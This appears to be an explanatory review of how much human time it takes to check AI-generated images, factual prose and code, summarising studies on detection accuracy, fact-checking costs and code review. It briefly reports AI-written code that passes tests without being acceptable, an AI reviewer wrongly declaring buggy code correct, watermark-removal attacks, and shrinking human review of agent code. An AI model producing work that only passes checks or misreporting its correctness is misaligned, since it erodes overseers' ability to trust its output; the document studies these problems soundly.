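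Extra viewing time helped most with images of objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a rucksack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on these images rose by 18 points when viewing time went from one second to unlimited, compared with 11 points for images with faulty anatomy or an overly glossy style. People may also pay too little attention to objects. When participants explained their verdicts, 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned faults in objects. But the researchers examined 218 of the harder images and found faulty objects in 59% of them and faulty anatomy in 51%.

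Looking for longer than five seconds did little to improve viewers' accuracy on real photographs. A flaw can prove that a picture is fake, but no feature proves that a photograph is real, so the viewer can only fail to find anything wrong. The resulting false alarms matter more when fakes are rare. If 20 of 1,000 pictures were fake, a viewer who performed as Kamali's participants did at 20 seconds would catch about 16 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 225 real photographs, so 93% of the flagged pictures would be real.

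### Why newer results disagree

People's accuracy at identifying images from newer generators varies widely between studies. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 adults on portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. Participants were right 85.2% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on pictures of men and women from Midjourney v7. They took an average of 7.3 seconds per image and were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

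The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the images. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result, as someone trying to deceive people would. Kim and Kim had the generators recreate real portraits, and gave each participant four practice images with the answers.

Kamali and colleagues measured how much hand-picking can affect how hard AI images are to detect. They took 39 of their selected images and generated at least 11 more from each one's prompt, without choosing among them. The selected images were harder to detect than 84% of the unselected ones. The effect was largest for the most deceptive images. Where participants had identified the selected image only 30% to 50% of the time, their accuracy was 31 percentage points higher on the unselected images from the same prompt.

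The choice of generator can make an even larger difference. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) started with 200 photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They had six generators recreate each one from the same description, and they didn't hand-pick the results. The 136 lay participants recognized 93.0% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus as fake, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also judged 36% of the real photographs to be fake, including just over half of the receipts.

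This is the best-controlled of the newer comparisons, and it implies that the 82% ceiling from 2024 is out of date for the strongest generators. A figure for how well people detect AI images means little unless readers know which generator made the images and how the pictures in the test were selected.

Accuracy also varies with the viewer's age and profession. In Kim and Kim's experiment, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* reports that people who work with images professionally were better than others at identifying where a picture came from.

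The newer studies also seem to conflict on whether slower answers are more accurate. Pavão's participants were more accurate when they took longer, but in Tan and colleagues' study, the fastest fifth of answers (median 12 seconds) were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth (median 123 seconds) 61%.

Participants in both studies chose how long to look, so neither study shows how extra time would affect accuracy on a given image. Careful people take longer, which makes extra time seem to help, but everyone takes longer over confusing images, which makes it seem to hurt. Kamali avoided this problem by setting time limits at random, and found that extra time stopped helping within 20 seconds.

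### Experts, crowds and machines

Expertise that is decisive for checking an image's accuracy helps much less in judging whether the image is real. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones from OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. The radiologists, who had between 4 and 20 years of experience, identified 45% of the synthetic X-rays and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones as synthetic.

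Their detection rate was 56% when the generator worked only from a written description and 34% when it added the disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person. Anyone with a normal scan of their own could use the second method to fake an illness. In a separate study of brain scans, *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists were right 49% and 52% of the time.

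The chest radiologists did much better when they had a real image for comparison. The researchers took the synthetic X-rays that each radiologist had missed in the harder group and showed each one beside a real X-ray of the same condition. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. But staff in a hospital or an insurance office rarely have a matching real image, and nobody has told them that an image is fake.

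Group discussion doesn't solve the problem either. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum where members debate whether pictures and videos are real. After 12 hours, the community's verdict was right on 72% of 285 posts with a known answer. Kamali's participants did equally well in one second, although the forum's posts were newer and the people who submitted them wanted to test the other members. Over the year, members also became more likely to call real material fake.

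AI systems have recently become better than most people at detecting AI-generated portraits in one test. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 image-reading models on the portraits Kim and Kim had used. No model released by June 2026 clearly beat adults in their twenties, who scored 88.5%, but in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait but also labelled 23% of the real photographs fake. Across all 19 models, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different example images.

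Those portraits were a year old by then, so an advantage on them may not carry over to the newest generators. Tan and colleagues tested four earlier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the dispute photographs. None labeled a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

### Provenance records

Kamali and colleagues established that their 149 photographs were real by checking when each one was taken, who took it and who published it. These details are part of a picture's provenance, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. Checking provenance doesn't require skill at spotting visual flaws, and it doesn't become harder as image generators improve.

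Technical standards are meant to put that record in the file itself. Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA, attach a signed history to an image when a camera or program creates it. Software can then check whether the signature is valid and whether the file has changed since. SynthID, a Google system, instead hides a watermark in the image. For medical scans, the chest X-ray study recommends measures including digital signatures and a log of every transfer. Tan and colleagues want courts to combine such records with trained human reviewers and AI screening.

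People seldom check where a picture came from unless prompted. On the Reddit forum, Elmas found that 4% of the comments that gave reasons traced the picture to its source, while 70% relied on how it looked. The forum's automatic summaries of each debate mentioned the picture's source over four times as often as those comments did.

A record shows only where an image came from. It could confirm that a program made the teacher's skull image, but the anatomist would still have to notice the missing openings. Many images have no record, because older cameras and many programs don't create one and social networks often remove it when someone uploads a picture. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that an image is fake. Watermarks can also be removed or forged. Elmas cites research in which such attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker knew how the system worked.

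## Factual prose

Factual prose takes longer to check than to read, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one and the checker has to find a source for each claim. A careful viewer can spot slack strings in a generated image of a guitar, but rereading "born in 1942" doesn't reveal whether the year should be 1943.

Checking even a simple text can take much longer than reading it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had AI systems write short biographies, which averaged 110 to 155 words depending on the system. Most adults can read that much in under a minute. Freelancers paid $15 to $25 an hour checked the biographies against Wikipedia at a cost of $4 each, which works out to 10 to 16 minutes per biography.

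### Checking one claim at a time

Checking sentence by sentence is too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences in these biographies contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it didn't. Min and colleagues therefore split each biography into single facts and scored it by the share that Wikipedia supported. The systems from early 2023 scored between 42% and 71%.

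*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. An AI answers that callers normally pay a fee and that the number to call is 119.

The checker first splits the answer into claims that each make sense alone. For a simple text, this takes no special knowledge and software can do most of it, though people revising the software's lists for *FActScore* often merged or split items. Names have to replace pronouns and other vague references, because nobody can check "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film it means.

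For each claim, the checker then needs a current source they have reason to trust. Nearly half of the questions in Niwa and colleagues' collection, such as those about tax rules and product features, have answers that can change. A government page is enough for the ambulance claim. A technical claim may need a specialist who knows which papers to look for and which ones later work has overturned.

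Comparing a claim with its source is often easy. If the page states that ambulances are free, a claim that they charge a fee is wrong. Other errors take more reading to find. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by Perplexity, an AI search engine. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven others, the checker had to read the whole page and notice that it didn't mention something in the claim, such as a film that an actress had supposedly appeared in.

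Finally, the checker has to look for what the answer leaves out. For example, a visitor would want to know that the hospital may charge for treatment even though the ambulance is free. Checking each claim in the answer won't reveal that omission, so the checker has to know the subject already, as the anatomist did with the skull. *FActScore* doesn't measure omissions, and a system can raise its score by writing less.

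### What one claim costs

Niwa and colleagues paid three professional annotators to check the same 1,952 claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Each judgement took about three minutes and cost $2.50. An answer contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking a whole answer takes one person about 34 minutes and costs about $28, or about $85 if three people check it.

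Someone starting from scratch would probably need longer, because software had already found up to ten web pages for each claim, all from approved sites. The researchers also excluded PDF files because long documents would have taken the annotators too much time. The pages still weren't enough to settle 29% of the claims. Of the rest, 21% were wrong, but the answers came from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current systems may do much better.

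The freelancers who checked biographies were far quicker per claim, since one Wikipedia page covered most of what they needed. Research reports take much longer to check. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked reports by AI agents that search the scientific literature. The project took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, and a single hard claim could take hours.

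| Text | Checkers | Where they looked | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (Min and colleagues) | Freelance fact-checkers | Mostly one Wikipedia page | Roughly 15 to 35 seconds |
| Answers about online rumours (Niwa and colleagues) | Professional annotators | Up to ten web pages, found in advance | 3 minutes |
| Research reports (*DeepFact*) | Mostly PhD students in the field | The research literature | Over 25 minutes, across up to four rounds of checking |

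The top and bottom rows are estimates from total pay and total hours. The rows still differ enough to suggest that the time per claim depends mainly on how much searching the checker has to do.

A writer can take advantage of this by having the AI work only from documents that the checker knows. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes an economics course in which an AI turned the lecturer's slides and readings into a ten-minute podcast, a list of common questions and a study guide each week. A tutor checked everything against the same slides and readings. The tutor estimated that producing and checking each week's set took about 30 minutes, most of it spent checking. Each check served all 85 students, so the five weeks took less than two minutes of staff time per student. If the students had each asked a chatbot, each would have received a different answer to check.

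### Automated fact-checkers

*FActScore* included a program to automate the checking by looking up each fact in Wikipedia. In 2024, a team at Google released another, SAFE, which rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, runs up to five Google searches on it, and has a language model judge the results.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these programs with people. Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The *FActScore* program matched that verdict on 70% of facts, SAFE on 84%, and the researchers' own program, BAFE, on 89%. BAFE searches the web only for facts it can't find on Wikipedia. SAFE cost 49 cents per biography and took 29 minutes when it checked facts one after another, while BAFE cost 7 cents and took 7 minutes.

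Some of the remaining disagreement is over facts that are open to debate. When Min and colleagues had two people check the same biographies, the two agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on which AI had written the text. The researchers attributed only about a fifth of the disagreements to carelessness, and in most of the others the answer was debatable. For example, one biography called Gerhard Fischer an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article does too, but according to the article, someone else invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one.

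A program can also score AI systems accurately but check individual texts poorly. The best versions of the *FActScore* program came within two percentage points of the human score for a whole system, because the facts they wrongly accepted offset the facts they wrongly rejected. This offsetting doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular sentence is true.

Programs built to check simple facts do badly on research claims. SAFE, one such program, was right about 56% of the claims in *DeepFact*. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built an agent that checks research claims by reading whole papers. It was right 83% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. The comparison probably overstates the new agent's advantage, because the experts had revised the answer key after reading its arguments.

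Niwa and colleagues gave six language models claims to check, each with the web page needed to do so. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on background details. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was 67% accurate on direct answers and 77% accurate on background details. The difference was statistically significant for only three models. An overall accuracy score would hide it, because there are about two and a half times as many background claims.

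Checking factual prose with AI is cheap, but it usually costs more than writing it with AI. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading news articles and an AI agent fact-check them. The average article cost 1.5 cents to write and 18 cents to check. For the two cheapest models, writing an article cost about 0.1 cents and checking it cost over 20 cents, up to 169 times as much.

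These costs are for an AI checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, not a human. The highest ratios of checking cost to writing cost are mainly due to cheap writing. Checking an article cost 15 to 22 cents whichever model had written it, while the cost of writing one varied more than thirtyfold. A human judgement on a single claim in Niwa and colleagues' project cost 14 times as much as the AI's check of a whole article. But the AI could use only public web pages, so it couldn't settle claims that required an expert or private records.

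### Errors planted in scientific papers

Medical editors have tested peer review, the best-known case of specialists checking prose, by planting errors in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

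Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise with 607 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Training some of them after the first paper helped only slightly. The true detection rate could be somewhat higher, because reviewers may not write down every fault they notice.

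*DeepFact* reports a recent test of how accurately experts check AI-written text. The checkers were PhD students who had published in the field, had posed the research questions themselves, and had picked the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers, which they had to pass to receive full pay. They judged 60.8% of these test claims correctly.

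Of the 143 such claims in the test set, 120 had a planted error, so a checker who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, higher than the specialists did. Their score implies that they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many sound claims they wrongly rejected. They still did better than the medical reviewers, possibly because they had to give a verdict on each listed claim, whereas a journal reviewer has to decide what to check.

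*DeepFact* found that checkers' expertise was narrow. In a pilot, a specialist in one area of language-model research was slower and less accurate when checking a report on a neighbouring area. Adding a second checker from a nearby field often increased agreement without improving accuracy, because the second checker tended to defer to the first. Checkers' attention also faded over long reports, which can contain hundreds of claims.

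Reviewers may overlook a claim. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students with reviewing experience listed and checked the claims in 36 papers, three students to a paper. On average, a student found 68% of the claims on a combined list that people and an AI system had drawn up. Of the claims they listed, the students marked 54% as unverified.

### Invented citations

A citation makes checking easier only if it is real and supports the claim. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity's citations had little correlation with whether its facts were right. Checking that a cited work exists usually takes one search and no expertise, but checking that it supports the claim requires reading it.

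Reviewers often don't look up the references in a paper. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites a field report on submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in which at least 50 of the 300 papers examined contained invented citations. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the affected papers without noticing. They had the skill to catch these errors, but checking dozens of references in every paper takes time, and reviewers get little credit for it.

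Cao explains this with a condition much like the threshold in the search model. Checking is worthwhile when its reliability, multiplied by the value of telling good work from bad, exceeds its cost. Courts have made missed errors more serious for lawyers. A federal court in New York sanctioned attorneys in 2023 for filing citations that an AI had invented, and another in Pennsylvania began requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. Cao concludes that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because a missed error costs them more than checking does. The argument is plausible, but Cao supports it with the court orders rather than a count of the invented citations that still reach the courts.

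News answers have a similar problem with sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. A reader who checked only the facts would therefore miss many of the faults. The assistants have changed since then, so the percentages may no longer hold.

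### Spot-checks of long texts

Few people check every claim in a long document. They check some of them and, if those hold up, accept the rest. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much such a check is worth. Suppose a text contains *n* claims, of which *f* are wrong, and a checker who never misjudges a claim picks *b* of them at random. The text passes if the checker happens to pick none of the wrong ones:

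chance of passing = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

Here C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims out of *n*. When the text is long and has few errors, the chance is close to exp(−*bf*/*n*), so the number of claims to check has to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

If a text has 20 claims, two of them wrong, and a checker examines ten at random, the chance that both errors fall outside the sample and the text passes is 24% (10/20 × 9/19). If the text has 200 claims and still only two errors, the chance rises to 90% (190/200 × 189/199).

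A reader can judge how far to trust a text that has passed by using Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that it is free of errors. We assume that half of all texts are free of errors and the other half have the number of errors shown in the table.

| Claims in text | Errors in a flawed text | Claims checked | Chance that a flawed text passes | Chance that a text that passes has no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
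| 20 | 2 | 10 | 24% | 81% |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 53% |
| 200 | 2 | 103 | 23% | 81% |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 34% | 75% |

For the long text with two errors, ten clean checks raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 53%. The reader would need 103 checks to reach the same confidence as for the short text. At three minutes each, that would take about five hours instead of half an hour.

Spot-checks fail mostly when errors are rare, and errors become rarer as AI systems improve. Length alone matters less. In the bottom row, errors are as common in the long text as in the short one, and ten checks still find at least one about two thirds of the time.

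Long texts are less likely to be flawless than short ones, so assuming that half of all texts are flawless, whatever their length, is too generous to long ones. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 20 claims has an 82% chance of being free of errors before anyone checks it, and a text of 200 claims has a 13% chance. Checking ten claims and finding them all correct raises these chances to 90% and 15%. A spot-check can reveal that a long text is bad, but it does little to establish that every claim in it is right.

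AI systems may also make errors at a higher rate in longer texts. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for biographies of different lengths. About 5.5% of the facts in the 100-word biographies were wrong or unsupported, compared with 9.5% in the 500-word ones. Their experiments suggest that the rate rose because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably and added less reliable details. If the number of facts grew in proportion to length, a 500-word biography had between eight and nine times as many errors as a 100-word one.

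Real checkers also misjudge some of the claims they examine. If a checker recognises 60% of the wrong claims they examine, which is within the range for the specialists in *DeepFact*, the 20-claim text passes 49% of the time instead of 24%, and the 200-claim text passes 94% of the time.

Instead of choosing claims at random, checkers can check only those that directly answer the question. In Niwa and colleagues' data, these were a quarter of all claims, or about three per answer, and checking them would take around nine minutes instead of 34. Of those the annotators could settle, 22% were wrong, about the same rate as for background claims, so this approach finds the most harmful errors first. It leaves the rest of the text unchecked, which matters if someone later quotes a background detail.

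### The load on reviewers and preprint servers

Ma argues that the effort of producing a plausible scientific paper used to filter out much careless work before review. AI has removed much of that effort but has not reduced the work of reviewing by as much. Reviewing was already a large burden. Cao cites an estimate that it took more than 100 million hours worldwide in 2020.

The growth is easiest to see in papers that follow a template. Cao describes a surge in studies that use NHANES, a US health survey, to link a single factor to a health outcome. The rate of such papers had been steady for years, then rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. Many analysed the same pairs of factor and outcome. The timing suggests that AI was a cause but doesn't prove it, and reviewers have to spend time on each paper either way.

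Some reviewers also use AI. Ma cites a *Nature* report that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. If the author and the reviewer both rely on AI, a paper may be published without anyone having checked its claims.

Ma thinks part of the remedy is for authors to supplement their prose with a "blueprint", a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that different people can check different parts. Authors know these links, but when they write prose they arrange them for easy reading and leave some out. Drawing up a blueprint takes expert judgement, and Ma has so far built only a prototype.

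According to a commentary that Ma cites, AI-written surveys of existing research are flooding preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the largest server in that field, began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before submission, because AI had made papers without new results easy to write.

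## Computer code

A computer can run a program, so part of checking code takes almost no human time. Unlike a false sentence, a broken program often crashes or returns an answer that a simple test shows to be wrong. The rest requires a person who can read code and knows what the program is for.

Software teams check a change in stages. They first see whether the program runs, then run the project's tests, which are small programs that give the code an input and compare the result with the expected answer. A colleague reads the change, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, decides whether to accept it. After that, users give the code inputs that none of these people thought of.

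### A date function that passes its tests

Suppose an insurer asks an AI for a function that works out when a one-year policy is due for renewal. The AI writes two lines of Python:

```python
def renewal_date(start):
    return start.replace(year=start.year + 1)
```

The function keeps the day and month and adds one to the year. The AI also supplies three tests: 15 March 2026 should give 15 March 2027, 31 December 2026 should give 31 December 2027, and 28 February 2027 should give 28 February 2028. All three pass. Together they run every line of the function, so a test coverage tool reports 100%.

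If a customer buys a policy on 29 February 2028, the function tries to create the date 29 February 2029 in Python. That date doesn't exist, so the program stops with an error.

| Layer | Human time for this function | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| It runs | Seconds | It works for one date |
| It passes its tests | Seconds to run them, minutes to choose them | It works for three dates |
| A reviewer reads it | A minute or two | The fault, if the reviewer thinks of leap years |
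| A maintainer accepts it | A few minutes more | Whether it suits the firm's contracts and its other code |
| Customers use it | None until it fails | The fault, on 29 February 2028 |

The times are rough guesses for a function this short. Adding tests helps only if someone chooses the right ones. The date 29 February comes up once in 1,461 days, so a hundred randomly chosen dates have only a 7% chance of including it. A computer could expose the crash in under a second by trying every date in a four-year cycle. But most programs have more possible inputs than that. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, for example, has more than 10³⁸.

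Once the crash is found, someone at the insurer still has to read the contract and decide whether the function should return 28 February or 1 March as the policy's due date. Either date would pass a test that only checks for crashes.

AI reviewers have the same difficulty when the right answer depends on the business. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed small Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time, including one in the leap-year rule for centuries. For bugs that took knowledge of a particular field to recognise, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Claude reviewed a function with the wrong interpolation method five times, and each time it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

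### How fast people read code and how much they catch

Researchers measured code review long before AI wrote code. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Myers (1978) gave 59 experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. On average they found about a third, whether they ran the program or read it in groups. Pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings were the most efficient. Two people who each find a third of the errors would together find about 56% if their misses were independent, but fewer if they tend to overlook the same errors.

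Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied records from programmers on a training course who reviewed their own code. Those who read 200 lines an hour or fewer caught more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, a person needs ten hours to read 2,000 lines, which an AI agent can write in minutes.

Companies have mostly made code review manageable by keeping changes small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change was 24 lines long, and most changes had one reviewer. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing about four changes, or roughly 40 minutes per change. Reading 24 lines at 200 lines an hour would take seven minutes, so most of the time probably went on understanding the surrounding code and discussing the change.

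The Google study recorded time but didn't measure what share of bugs reviewers caught. Google's developers also valued review for keeping code readable and for teaching colleagues how the system works. A team that reviews less may lose these benefits even if no more bugs get through.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on AI and programming time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

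The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The researchers also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. On the tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting, and saved some time on writing code and looking things up, so review alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

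Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of their checking went into code that nobody used. Three quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. The projects were large and had high standards, and the developers knew them very well, so AI could help these developers less than it could help someone new to a project.

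Lijo reproduced the 19% from the public data and showed that the size of the increase depends on the choice of average. The time for a typical task rose by 19%, but total hours rose by 24%, because times with AI were more spread out and a few very long tasks added many hours. The AI tasks were somewhat harder by chance, and without an adjustment for this, total hours rose by 34%. When Lijo used a more cautious method to account for the small number of developers, the margin of error around the 19% figure just included zero.

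Nobody did the same task twice, so the data also can't show how often AI helped. It may have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Lijo also found that developers spent 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without on fixing their pull requests after a reviewer had sent comments, a difference that could be due to chance.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and found that the experimental design no longer worked well. From August 2025, METR (2026) followed ten of the original developers and 47 new ones through more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error included zero.

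The true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR concludes that AI probably did speed up these developers by early 2026, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much.

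Other methods give larger and less reliable numbers. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code that the tasks they gave the agent would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long by hand, and regards this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

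### Passing tests and being acceptable

A pull request can pass every test and still need work before a maintainer will accept it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much work. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its pull requests closely and found that none was fit to merge (add to the project) without changes.

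Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four acceptable, about a third of the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the tasks from scratch. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample, and the people who made them weren't the projects' maintainers.

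In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software that uses tests to grade solutions. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those earlier human solutions, so their verdicts partly reflect changing standards and personal taste. METR allowed for this by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even then, acceptance was about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of these rejected solutions broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others worked but were badly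 written or ignored the project's conventions.

The gap looks even larger when METR expresses it as the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes if the maintainers had to accept the code. These lengths are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

The agents had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their code after a reviewer comments. This put the AI at a disadvantage, but METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped it. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style faults.

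Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request for one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had people screen the tests. When METR's maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable code.

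The formula for office tasks also applies to code. If an agent's work on three-hour tasks is acceptable half of the time, trying the agent first saves time only when review takes less than 90 minutes. If the work is acceptable a quarter of the time, the limit falls to 45 minutes. A reviewer who can repair a nearly finished attempt can spend longer and still save time.

### What happens to pull requests from AI agents

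AI agents have submitted many pull requests to public projects since 2025. The AIDev collection, which many researchers use, contains 932,791 of them from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

Maintainers of popular projects merged 61% of the 11,048 closed pull requests from agents counted in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). *VeeReview* cites a 46% rejection rate for agents' bug fixes.

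Pull requests are often rejected for reasons other than errors in the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the main reasons included duplicated work, reviewers who never finished, and failed builds or tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

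*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, with less discussion per line. This doesn't show that agents' code took less time to check, because GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, records when a reviewer responds but not how long they spent reading.

The same study found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the 14% that is normal for human code. However, for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human code was 21.5%. Whether agent code now gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

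Open-source projects for AI research show a similar pattern, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. From 2024 to 2026, people consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from "fleet operators", the contributors who automated their work the most. The median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, and reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines.

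### Whether reviewers keep looking

Reviewers who see a lot of agent code start to approve more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate for it rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Approval of human code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The typical agent pull request didn't get smaller either.

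A second study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. This counts against the idea that the agents got better, since better agents should have raised approval for new and experienced reviewers alike. But about a third of reviewers didn't follow the pattern. Some of those who did may have learned which parts of an agent's work needed attention, in which case fewer comments would be a sign of skill.

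These results are consistent with the finding that more agent pull requests now get a human review, because a project can require someone to approve every change even as reviewers read less before approving each one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The company roughly reached that target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

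Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated reviewers soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. But the rates at which developers undid changes or fixed them later stayed flat.

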